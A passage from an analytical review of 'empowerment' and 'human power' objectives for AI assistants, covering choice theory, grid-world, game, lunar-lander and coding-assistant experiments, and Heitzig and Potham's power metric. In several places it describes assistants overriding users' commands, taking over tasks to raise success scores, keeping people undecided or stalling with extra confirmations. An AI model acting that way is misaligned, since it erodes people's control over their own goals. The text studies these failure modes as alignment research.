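Nehring (1999) describes this kind of preference as one for "more opportunities in expectation". POWER has the same structure as Kreps's formula, with reward functions in place of tastes. Both are calculated by taking each possible goal in turn, finding the best a person could do if she had that goal, and averaging the results. This is a better argument for keeping her options open than one based only on the number of options, because it explains why she would want them. It can even justify keeping options she hasn't asked for, since she may not foresee all her tastes. Ahn and Sarver worked out how to recognize someone who completely overlooks tastes that she turns out to have when she chooses.

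Kreps's model assumes that a larger set of options is never worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) relaxes this assumption so that a person may sometimes prefer to limit her options in advance, as when someone on a diet would rather not have cake in the house.

### Whether freedom is a matter of counting

Some economists and philosophers have tried to measure freedom of choice without considering what anyone wants. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that if three plausible principles hold, sets of options must be ranked by how many options they contain, with more options always offering more freedom. The principles are that any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than either one alone, and that adding the same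 new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more.

Having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a bus, because neither leaves any choice. If we add a bicycle to both, the resulting pairs must also offer equal freedom. We can repeat such swaps to replace every member of a set, one at a time, without changing how much freedom it offers. Any two sets of the same size therefore offer equal freedom, and adding an option always increases it.

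The weak point in Pattanaik and Xu's principles is the assumption that adding the same option to two sets never changes which set offers more freedom. A red car alone and a train alone may offer equal freedom, but adding a blue car to each seems to do more for the person who has the train. Empowerment has the same weakness when each action has only one possible result, because it then ranks situations by the number of end states, as their principles do. If a car's colour is part of the state, the red and blue cars count as two outcomes, just as the train and the blue car do.

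The economist Amartya Sen argued that a choice among three options a person finds bad, awful and gruesome gives her less freedom than a choice among three she finds good, excellent and superb. He thought we can't judge how free someone is without considering what she has reason to value, an idea he developed in his work on people's capabilities.

The philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar point in 1979, in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*, by comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion but had very few traffic lights. Only some people worship, and not very often, whereas traffic lights stop drivers in London many times a day. If we counted the acts that each country prevented, Albania might count as freer. Taylor thought this absurd, because religion matters far more to people than an uninterrupted drive.

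An empowerment calculation might avoid Taylor's conclusion if its time horizon were long enough. A red light changes where a driver can be in one minute but hardly affects where she can be by evening, whereas a ban on worship removes the same options at every horizon. But the calculation would give the right answer only because of how long each restriction lasts. A permanent roadblock that closed a hundred unimportant side streets would still count as worse than the closure of the only church.

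In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the political philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring a person's freedom by counting her options. He argues that freedom has "non-specific" value, which doesn't come from the value of the particular things she is free to do. One reason is that nobody, including her, knows which options will turn out to matter. Another is that having choices may be part of living well, whichever option she takes. On this view, a person with three dreadful options can be as free as a person with three excellent ones, and still be much worse off.

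This is a good answer to Sen and Taylor if the task is to measure freedom, but it is a weaker defense of making a count of options an assistant's only objective. Carter claims that freedom has some value of its own, and a person can accept that while caring about other things too. An assistant that maximized the count would sacrifice any of those things for slightly more options.

### The hospital and the storerooms

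Suppose a person is in a hallway with four blocked doors. One leads to a hospital and the other three lead to storerooms. A robot has time to clear either the hospital door or all three storeroom doors. Nine in ten people who come to this hallway want the hospital, and the tenth is equally likely to want any of the three storerooms.

Clearing the hospital door lets a person choose between the hospital and the hallway, so her empowerment is 1 bit. Clearing the three storeroom doors instead lets her choose among the storerooms and the hallway, which gives her 2 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore clears the storerooms, and the nine people in ten who want to go to the hospital can't get there. Counting rearrangements of people's preferences also favors the storerooms, because if each of the four destinations takes a turn as the most popular, it is a storeroom in three cases out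 of four.

A defender might extend the horizon to include the many things a person can do once she recovers her health, but this would also add options in the storerooms. If they contain ten boxes, each of which she could leave on the shelf or put on the floor, there are 1,024 possible arrangements, or 10 bits. Counting only options that someone might reasonably want doesn't solve the problem either, because a few people do want each of the storerooms.

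Weighting each destination by how likely she is to want it, as Kreps's formula does, solves the problem. If reaching the place she wants is worth 1 and reaching anywhere else is worth 0, the hospital door scores 0.9 and the three storeroom doors together score 0.1. If all four destinations were equally likely, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.75, and counting doors would also have led to the right choice. The formula can also account for the stakes. If reaching the hospital matters 100 times as much to those who need it as reaching a storeroom does to those who want one, the robot should clear the hospital door whenever more than one person in 101 needs it.

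Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that in earlier models of this kind, a person's choices among sets can't show how likely she thinks a taste is, as distinct from how strongly she would feel it. Someone who insists on keeping the hospital door clear may expect to need it, or may think that unlikely but be very afraid of being without it. The robot can rank the doors without separating probability from stakes, but it needs to separate them when it gets new evidence about where she is going, because that evidence changes only the probabilities. Sadowski separates them by observing how a person's choices among sets change as she receives information.

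At this point the robot is inferring her goal again. Suppose she is carrying a box, and that nine in ten people heading to a storeroom carry one, compared with one in twenty heading to the hospital. The probability that she wants a storeroom then rises from 10% to 67%. If the stakes are equal and she is equally likely to want each storeroom, the robot should now clear the storeroom doors instead. If it is wrong about how often patients carry boxes, it would make the same sort of mistake as any other system that infers goals.

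Still, the weights don't need to be very accurate. With equal stakes, the hospital door is the better choice whenever more than half of the people want it, so a robot that believes the figure is 90% when it is really 60% still clears the right door. Omitting a goal does more damage than misjudging its weight. If the hallway also had a door to a chapel and the robot's list of goals left it out, the chapel would get a weight of zero. A robot that counted places might have cleared that door because it led somewhere new. A designer could guard against this by spreading part of the weight evenly over every place the person could reach, using a larger part if they trust the list less.

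## Assistants trained to raise empowerment, and what the tests found

Researchers usually test an assistant of this kind by giving a person a goal, hiding it from the assistant and counting how often the person reaches it. In most of these tests, a program stands in for the person. The method shows whether raising empowerment helps with goals the assistant doesn't know, but it shows much less about whether the person stays in charge of what happens.

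Du and colleagues trained their assistants on a reward with two parts:

R = R_original + c × (the person's estimated empowerment).

The first part covers whatever a designer can specify without knowing her goal, such as avoiding collisions. The number c sets how much her empowerment counts.

### Freeing a trapped person

Du and colleagues' first test takes place on a small grid. A simulated person tries to go straight to a goal square, but she is trapped by blocks that only the assistant can move. There are two blocks if she starts in a corner and four if she starts in the centre. The assistant can see where she and the blocks are, but not which square is her goal. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if she had not reached her goal after 1,000 steps.

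For comparison, they tested goal inference with different lists of candidate goals. The table gives the share of trials in which she reached her goal, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Assistant | Person starts in the centre | Person starts in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.10) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
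| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% (3.30) | 92% (4.51) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (4.80) | 100% (5.24) |
| Raises the variance proxy | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |

When its list of possible goals was short and correct, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and took about half as many steps from the centre, but it often failed when the list was wrong or very long. The step counts cover only successful trials, so the figure of 2.27 steps excludes the half of the trials in which the person never reached her goal.

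In every failure, the assistant was mistaken or unsure about the goal and put a block on top of it. The person then waited in the next square, and because she had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more and left the block where it was. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant that switched to raising her empowerment at this point would move the block off the goal.

An assistant with a slightly better model of people would do the same. Someone who walks up to a block and stops there probably wants to be where the block is, and a real person would say so. The test is good evidence that raising empowerment avoids one kind of disaster, but the goal-inference assistant used for comparison was simple.

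*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* made the grid harder by using 5, 7 and 10 blocks as well as 2. The assistant first acts at random alongside the simulated person. It then uses the contrastive estimate of her effective empowerment as its reward, improves its policy a little and repeats the cycle with new recordings of how the two behave.

With two blocks, Du and colleagues' method did as well as the contrastive assistant and learned faster. With more blocks, it did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the contrastive assistant did clearly better than both. The contrastive assistant did far worse when it counted only the current step's reward instead of planning ahead, perhaps because the first move in clearing a path often doesn't help the person until the second is made.

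### Doors and dead ends

Du and colleagues' assistant needs a simulator to try out what the person could do. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted an assistant that could learn to help just by watching. The agent it helps, called the leader, is a program in all their experiments.

They replaced empowerment with the leader's "choice", which they measured in three ways. The simplest is the number of states the leader might be in after a given number of steps. The second is the entropy of the leader's later state, which also accounts for how likely each state is. The third is the entropy of the leader's next action. All three depend on how the leader actually behaves, so they are closer to effective empowerment than to empowerment.

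A naive version of the entropy measure counts the assistant's own position as part of the state of the world, so the assistant could raise the score by moving around. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevented this by measuring how varied the leader's future is for a given course of action by the assistant.

They tested the first two measures in two small grid worlds. In one, a door separates the leader from an apple, and the door stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. In the other, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a dead end, so the assistant only has to avoid blocking the leader. With a long horizon and enough weight on later rewards, the assistant held the door open in the first world and stayed well out of the way in the second.

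With a short horizon, the assistant could hinder the leader. It stood in the entrance to the dead end and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few places to go. A long horizon presumably fixes this because the leader can walk in, eat the apple and walk out again before the assistant counts the leader's options. Du and colleagues' method was more erratic in the same worlds. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran it with every horizon from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the dead end clear at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both worlds.

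The assistant never learned where the apple was, but the researchers knew, and they used this to tell good settings from bad ones. If the dead end had contained a trap, they might have preferred the setting that kept the leader out. Tuning an assistant this way puts some information about goals back into it.

### Helping a partner in a game

For larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used the one-step measure, which is easy to compute. In a foraging game, two agents can eat an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The researchers trained a pair to do this together. They then kept one agent as the leader and trained a new partner from scratch, rewarding it only for how much choice the leader had. The new partner was about as useful as one that shared the leader's reward for apples.

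This result is striking because the one-step measure in effect measures how undecided the leader is. The leader has five possible moves. If one is clearly best, the measure is close to 0 bits, and if all five look equally good, it is 2.32 bits. The measure worked in this game because a leader waiting beside an apple for its partner has only one sensible move, while a leader with several apples to go for has many. It averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with a partner that moved at random.

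In other situations, the measure has the same flaw as effective empowerment, because someone who knows exactly what she wants gets a low score no matter how many options she has. An assistant that maximized it would have a reason to keep her undecided. In these games, Franzmeyer and colleagues also read the leader's action probabilities from its program, which no assistant could do with a person.

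In a game of tag, three pursuers chase the leader and three helpers try to protect it. Helpers rewarded according to how much choice the leader had protected it better than helpers that lost points whenever the pursuers caught it. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because captures are rare, while the reward for choice comes at every step. If so, the result shows that frequent feedback makes training easier, and gives little reason to think choice is a better aim than safety.

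Another test involved no movement. An assistant gave out three goods to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the three. When it distributed the goods at random, 34% of attempts to consume something failed. This fell to 8% when the assistant was trained on the consumers' preferences, and to between 7% and 8% when it was trained to increase their choice.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports tests in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. The "human" cook was a program that imitated recorded play. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

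| Kitchen | Contrastive empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive assistant scored highest in every kitchen, between 21% and 40% above an assistant that moved at random. The assistant that inferred the reward did no better than the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so beating it is weak evidence of how empowerment would compare with goal inference that works.

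In one recorded game, the assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. The researchers interpret this as following the human's lead. An assistant acting only to finish a dish quickly might have filled the other pot. But this is a single example, and the score doesn't distinguish between an assistant that follows and one that takes over.

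### Steadying a human pilot

In Du and colleagues' lunar-landing game, a real person fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to bring a lander down between two flags. A copilot can replace the player's command when it predicts that another would work clearly better. The copilot receives the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags.

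The copilot knew more about the goal than the assistant on the grid because its ordinary reward depended on landing at the right place. During training, it could learn which responses to a player's commands tended to get her there. Du and colleagues compared a copilot trained on this reward alone with one that also received a bonus for the variance of the places the lander could reach, their substitute for empowerment.

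They chose the weight on the bonus by testing values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. With a much larger weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. The simulated pilots were programs with particular faults. One, which gave a wrong command 30% of the time, landed successfully in 12% of games on its own, 9% with the ordinary copilot and 31% with the empowerment copilot. The bonus made almost no difference for another pilot, which tended to repeat its last command.

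The 20 human players were aged 21 to 49. After 25 practice games, each played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied the order so that practice would not favour either one. The copilots kept learning as people played. Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

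The survey results were less clear. On a scale from 1 to 7, players gave the statement that they had enough control over the lander's movement an average of 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one. They gave the statement that the copilot often overrode useful commands 4.5 with the empowerment copilot and 5.35 with the ordinary one. Both differences favour the empowerment copilot, but neither was statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for asking seven questions. The only significant difference was for the statement that the copilot made parts of the task easier. Twenty players may have been too few to detect a real difference in control.

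Even with the better copilot, the average player leaned towards agreeing that it overrode useful commands. Players' comments suggest this was because the copilot kept the lander steady and slow but left them less control over the left and right thrusters. Most found they could work with this. They gained influence over where the lander came down but lost some influence over what it did on the way, and the landing rate measures only where it came down.

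### A coding assistant that stops early

By 2025, researchers were applying the idea to large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can therefore write it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common complaint about coding assistants. The assistant suggests a large block of code, the programmer accepts it, and she then spends time fixing the part based on a wrong assumption about what she wanted. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has something to decide.

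The assistant is trained on finished programs. Each program is cut at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that followed. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole stretch of text. The training example is the longest stretch after the cut whose probability stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop.

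Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.9 and 0.6. As each token is added, the probability of the whole stretch falls from 0.95 to 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50. With a threshold of 0.8, the training example ends after the third token. Nobody has to rate suggestions or say what the program is for.

The link to empowerment is indirect. Learning which token the programmer writes can reduce an observer's uncertainty about the later text by at most the observer's initial uncertainty about that token. If the token was easy to predict, writing it gave her little effective empowerment, so the assistant may as well write it for her. The method assumes that she has a real choice where the text becomes hard to predict, but it doesn't check that she has more influence afterwards.

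Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with simulated programmers on 554 competition problems. A larger language model played the programmer, and could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to 10 tokens of its own. The same model had written the programs in the training data, so neither the training nor the test used code written by people. The table compares the share of problems solved with the empowerment assistant and with the best of the alternatives, which included untrained assistants and assistants trained to write suggestions of a fixed or random length.

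| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: empowerment | Gemma: best alternative | Llama as programmer: empowerment | Llama: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The empowerment assistant came first in all six comparisons, though its lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. Its improvement over an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens averages about 117% with the Gemma programmer and 98% with the Llama programmer. These results don't support the abstract's claim of an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained in the ordinary way. Only one of the six pairings comes close to that figure.

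Ellis and colleagues did not report how many problems the simulated programmers solved alone. Some of the weaker assistants may have made the programmers perform worse than they would have without help, in which case part of the empowerment assistant's lead comes from doing less harm.

In the study with people, eighteen participants each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew the order of the assistants. One assistant had the empowerment training, and the other was the same model with no training for the task and a 20-token limit on its suggestions.

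Fourteen of the 18 said they would most enjoy using the empowerment assistant (p = 0.015 on a one-sided test). Eleven thought its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other assistant, and deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, against 12.9. All but one said they had to delete the empowerment assistant's work less often.

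These results fit the idea that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but people may simply prefer short, infrequent suggestions. The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Shorter suggestions also leave less to delete. Relative to the average length of a suggestion, participants deleted more from the empowerment assistant (22%) than from the other (16%). A better comparison would have been an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions but chose where to stop at random.

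### Predictable text and decisions that matter

The method treats predictable text as text the programmer would be glad not to write. This is often true, since few people care about the line that opens a file or closes a loop. But predictability measures how well a model can guess what she will write, not her reasons for writing it. Someone who always ends letters to her mother with the same words is easy to predict because those words matter to her.

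Predictable text can also contain a choice. Suppose nine programs in ten round a price to the nearest cent and one in ten always rounds down. Before seeing a program, an observer has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about how it rounds. The training method uses only the text the programmer actually wrote. If she rounded to the nearest cent, that text had a probability of 0.9, which passes the 0.8 threshold, so the assistant learns to fill it in. The next programmer may work for a shop that has promised to round down. She can reject the suggestion, but only if she notices that it contains a choice.

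Unpredictable text can be just as unimportant. A model may be unable to guess whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "sum", so the assistant will stop there and leave her a decision she doesn't care about.

Which parts of a program count as obvious and which as undecided also depends on the model that predicts them. Ellis and colleagues deliberately withheld the problem statement from this model. With the statement, it could have predicted much more of the solution, and the assistant would have learned to write more of the program. A model that knew a programmer's earlier work could predict even more. If prediction alone decides what the assistant writes, a better predictor leaves the programmer less to write, even though what she cares about hasn't changed.

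The threshold also affects which text the assistant is trained to write. In the simulated tests, a stretch of text had to have a probability of at least about 0.8. For the study with people, Ellis and colleagues used a much looser threshold because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. By their formula, it allows any stretch with a probability above one in sixteen. The assistant that participants liked was therefore trained to write a good deal of text that a model would usually have predicted incorrectly.

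An assistant could instead ask which choices the programmer wants to make. Ellis and colleagues avoided questions because they interrupt people's work. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) accounted for these interruptions by rewarding agents for asking questions that take little effort to answer, as well as for completing tasks and following simulated users' preferences. On software and web-research tasks, these agents beat strong language models, including GPT-5, by an average of 16.7 points. Sun and colleagues were not trying to raise anyone's empowerment, but a well-chosen question can reveal preferences that an assistant can't predict, such as that a programmer cares about rounding.

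### What success leaves out

Task success is the main measure in most of these tests, and an assistant can achieve it by taking over. A robot that carried the trapped person to her goal would have scored 100% on the grid. So would a copilot that found the flags and ignored the player. Ellis and colleagues' own measure of good assistance has the same property. It gives a correct program a score of

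0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written),

and an incorrect one a score of 0. They designed it to penalize assistants that waste a programmer's effort. If she writes a correct 200-token program alone, the score is 0.90. If the assistant writes all of it and she only reads it, the score is 0.98.

The tests provide less evidence about speed. On the grid, raising empowerment was slower than inferring the goal from a correct list. Ellis and colleagues argue that their assistant lets people solve more tasks more quickly, but they don't report how long the work took their human participants or whether the participants' programs passed.

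People can object to an assistant that takes over, but they don't always do so, which makes their preferences an imperfect guide to autonomy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for ones that risked distorting someone's view of reality, leading them to value judgments that weren't authentically their own, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave higher ratings to conversations in which these risks were greater, so approval can be higher where there is more reason to worry about autonomy. The study doesn't show that the assistant's influence caused the higher ratings.

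Du and colleagues' questions about control and overriding come closest to measuring autonomy directly, but they produced the least conclusive results. Even clear results would have covered only part of autonomy, because the experimenters gave every player the same goal. The game could therefore test whether the copilot obeyed players' commands, but not whether it left them free to choose their own goals. The coding study had a similar limit. Participants had spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before they saw a suggestion, so many probably had a plan that an assistant was unlikely to change.

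In a more direct test, researchers would give people a task with several good solutions and let the assistant help from the start. They could then review the finished work with each person and ask which decisions she remembers making and how many of the others she would change.

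## Counting the goals a person can reach

Researchers judge these assistants mainly by how often a person reaches her goal, but they train them to maximize something else. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed an objective based on goal attainment, which they revised in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They object that channel capacity ignores what a person might want. It is also calculated as if she never made mistakes and knew exactly what each of her actions would do.

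If two buttons are mislabeled so that each opens the other's door, they give a person as much empowerment as correctly labeled ones. But if she trusts the labels, she never gets through the door she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from the outcome. In their example, a person reaches whichever of two goals she pursues 90% of the time. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal brings about the other, she never succeeds, but the observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal in both cases.

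### From goals to a score

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states in which the person would have what she wants. "Behind door C" is a goal, and so is "anywhere with a bed". Her goal-attainment capability for a goal g, written C(s, g), is 1 if the current state s is already in that set and 0 if she has no chance of reaching it. In all other cases,

C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g),

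where s′ is the next state and the average assumes that she is pursuing g. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so a goal she reaches later counts for less. If she has a 90% chance of getting through door C in two steps and no chance after that, and γ is 0.99, her capability is 0.99² × 0.9, or about 0.88.

Her individual power combines these numbers for all the goals she might have:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

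The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can reach k goals for certain, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power if we ignore delays. If doors B and C are open and the hallway is a third possible goal, she has 1.58 bits of power, the same as her empowerment.

The two measures give different values when something can go wrong. If each button opens the wrong door one time in ten, her power over the two doors is log₂(2 × 0.9²), or 0.70 bits. If the buttons always open the wrong door and she trusts the labels, the sum inside the logarithm is 0, so her power is undefined. The 2026 version avoids this by requiring every state to belong to at least one goal, so that she always attains something. Some of its examples drop this requirement, and scores can then be negative.

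### Why the formula has this shape

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from conditions they think such a measure should meet. The names of the goals shouldn't matter, and becoming more capable of reaching any goal should increase a person's power. If she is equally capable of reaching some goal in two situations, that goal shouldn't affect which situation gives her more power. Adding an unreachable goal should change nothing. Together, these conditions imply that the measure depends on a sum with one term per goal.

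The other conditions determine the exponent and the logarithm. Delaying everything shrinks every capability by the same factor. This shouldn't change how situations rank, so each term must be C raised to an exponent. A person's total power across two unrelated situations should be the sum of their power in each, which requires a logarithm. For example, someone who can choose among three shirts and four hats has 12 outfits, and log₂ 12 is log₂ 3 plus log₂ 4. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, so ζ must be greater than 1.

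The formula for C has weaker support. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest form that meets their conditions, which don't determine how to average over what might happen next. They set ζ to 2 partly for symmetry. With that value, someone who can bring about any of k outcomes scores log₂ k, and someone who gets one of the k at random, whatever she does, scores −log₂ k.

The preference for reliability is the condition most open to dispute. A person who gets the same result whatever she does scores 0 bits. With a ζ of 2, a person with two buttons that each work 60% of the time scores log₂(2 × 0.6²), or −0.47 bits. The measure therefore ranks no control above unreliable control unless each button works more than 71% of the time. Channel capacity narrowly reverses the ranking in the 60% case, giving the buttons 0.03 bits and no control 0.

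### Predicting behaviour without guessing the goal

To calculate C, the assistant has to predict what a person would do if she wanted the left door and what she would do if she wanted the right one. Goal inference uses the same kind of prediction, then reasons backwards from her behaviour to her goal. Heitzig and Potham leave out the backwards reasoning, partly because they think people's goals change and behaviour doesn't fully reveal them. Their assistant considers every goal in turn without forming a belief about which one she has.

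Counting the goals a person can reach keeps the assistant from settling on the wrong one. But it would still misjudge which goals she can reach if its model of how people act were wrong. It must also give goals some weight, because to plan, it needs to predict what she will do next, which depends on what she wants. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assume for this purpose that her goal may change at any time and that all goals are equally likely.

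The model of behaviour can include habits, social norms and limited attention. It can also make a person's reliability depend on her situation, which would give the assistant a reason to put her in situations where she chooses well. For example, the assistant might wait until she is fully awake before asking her to decide something. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would have no such reason.

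### How many options to offer

Suppose the assistant decides how many options to put in front of a person, each leading to a different goal. Heitzig and Potham assume that she picks the one she wants with probability

e^β/(e^β + k − 1),

where k is the number of options and β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 0, she picks at random. More options give her more goals she could reach but also more ways to go wrong, and her power is highest when k is about

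(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

When β and ζ are both 2, this is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6. The table gives the scores for several menus.

| Options | Chance she gets what she wants | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

An assistant that maximized empowerment would always add another option. Heitzig and Potham's assistant eventually stops adding options, which seems right for someone who has trouble choosing from long menus. But even with the best menu, that person ends up with something she didn't want 40% of the time.

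The best number of options also depends heavily on β and ζ. With ζ at 2, the best menu has 2 options when β is 1 and 19 when β is 3. With β at 2, it has 13 options when ζ is 1.5 and 3 when ζ is 3. If ζ is 2 and β is below 0.88, the best menu has only one option, so the assistant would make the choice for her.

The formula also assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting and that each extra one makes mistakes more likely. This might be true for a person choosing among a hundred similar insurance policies, but a person looking for her own station in an alphabetical list of a hundred would rarely pick the wrong one.

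### Asking before acting

Heitzig and Potham's assistant sometimes checks an order before carrying it out. In their example, a person wants it to do either A or B, and at each step she gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The assistant can commit to acting only after she has given an order and confirmed it a fixed number of times. If she fails to confirm, they start again.

Without confirmation, the assistant does the wrong thing 10% of the time. With one confirmation, the person has to make the same mistake twice in a row to mislead it, so the error rate falls to 1.2%. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.14%. But each question takes a step, and the person may slip while confirming a correct order and have to start over. With a discount of 0.99 per step, her capability for each goal is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two. The assistant therefore asks for the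 order and one confirmation.

The recommended number of confirmations depends on small modelling choices. The 2025 paper uses the same error rate and discount but recommends two confirmations, because it doesn't discount the final round. A more patient person, with a discount of 0.999, should get two even under the 2026 formula. As the error rate rises, the recommended number first increases and then falls. It falls because someone who makes many mistakes will often fail to confirm an order she meant to give.

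Repeating the question helps only if the person made a slip. If she asks for A because she has misunderstood what A does, she will confirm it every time, and the assistant would help her more by telling her what it is about to do.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant cares only about her present power. If it cares about her later power too, it has another reason to keep asking, because she can choose between A and B only until it acts. Heitzig and Potham note that this increases the number of confirmations. The extra questions would feel like stalling to a person who had made up her mind.

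### Promises that make the assistant predictable

Suppose an assistant can do task A or task B, and a person has two unlabelled buttons. If the assistant does A without waiting for her, the result is certain and her power is 0 bits. If it waits and privately plans to do A when she presses the first button and B when she presses the second, she has to guess. She gets what she wants half the time, so her power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, and she presses the right one 90% of the time, her power is 0.70 bits.

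The assistant therefore has a reason to tell her what the buttons do and keep its word. But it loses this reason if it thinks she would press the right button less than 71% of the time, because it would then score higher by doing A without asking. Channel capacity gives the labelled and unlabelled buttons the same score of 1 bit, because it doesn't depend on whether she knows what they do.

These results depend on what she is assumed to expect. In the 2025 version, she assumes the worst about anything the assistant hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this "not for realism" but because it gives the assistant a reason to make commitments. An assistant built this way may be easier to live with, but they chose its model of her partly to make it behave well, and a more accurate model might not have the same effect.

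*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* drops the worst-case assumption and considers a perfectly rational person who assigns some probability to every action the assistant hasn't ruled out. Suppose the assistant works out what it would do without a commitment and then commits to that. Its behaviour stays the same, but she can now predict it, so she can do at least as well as before whatever her goal is. Making some commitment is therefore at least as good as making none.

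The paper also claims that this commitment is the best one, but the two buttons are a counterexample. If she would press unlabelled buttons at random, the assistant's best uncommitted plan is to do A whichever button she presses. Committing to that plan scores 0 bits, but committing to the labels would score 1 bit, since a perfectly rational person would always press the correct button.

In practice, the assistant could not explain every detail of a complicated plan. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving it a few labelled buttons and having it assign a person's possible goals to them, so that one way of behaving serves all the goals under a button well. A household robot might have one button for "tidy up" and another for "stay out of the way". Finding the best grouping may be infeasible, so they propose an approximate method that starts with a few randomly chosen goals and repeatedly reassigns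 the others to whichever button serves them best.

### Maximizing softly

The assistant scores each action by the long-term power it expects people to have afterwards, giving most weight to the people with the least power, and usually but not always takes the one with the highest score. The probability of an action is proportional to

2^(b × its score in bits),

where the designer chooses b. In the 2025 paper's simulation, b ends at 5, which makes an action 32 times as likely as one that scores a bit lower. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximization.

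They recommend some randomness in the assistant's choices because its model of the world will contain errors and the measure will miss some aspects of power, which could be pushed to extremes if the assistant always took the top-scoring action. According to the abstract of Heitzig's talk at the GSAI Seminar (2025), full maximization would guarantee that the assistant does not disempower humanity, but only under its own model of the world and this definition of power. Some randomness also lets the assistant try things out and improve its model.

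Soft maximization is a weak safeguard against large errors. With b at 5, overestimating an action by 3 bits multiplies its odds against any other action by 32,768. A smaller b would reduce this effect but make the assistant more erratic. Even with b at 5, if one good action competes with 100 that each score one bit lower, the assistant takes one of the worse ones about three times in four.

### What the score leaves to the designer

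Counting goals is meant to stop the assistant from giving people control over things they don't care about. It works in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of the seven irrelevant switches. When the assistant lets the person choose among her four possible goals, her individual power is 2 bits, and when it lets her flip the switches instead, she can't reach any of the four. But this works only because the switches are not on the list of goals. If every final arrangement of the switches counts as a goal, letting her flip them scores 6 bits again, compared with 2.32 bits for the alternative.

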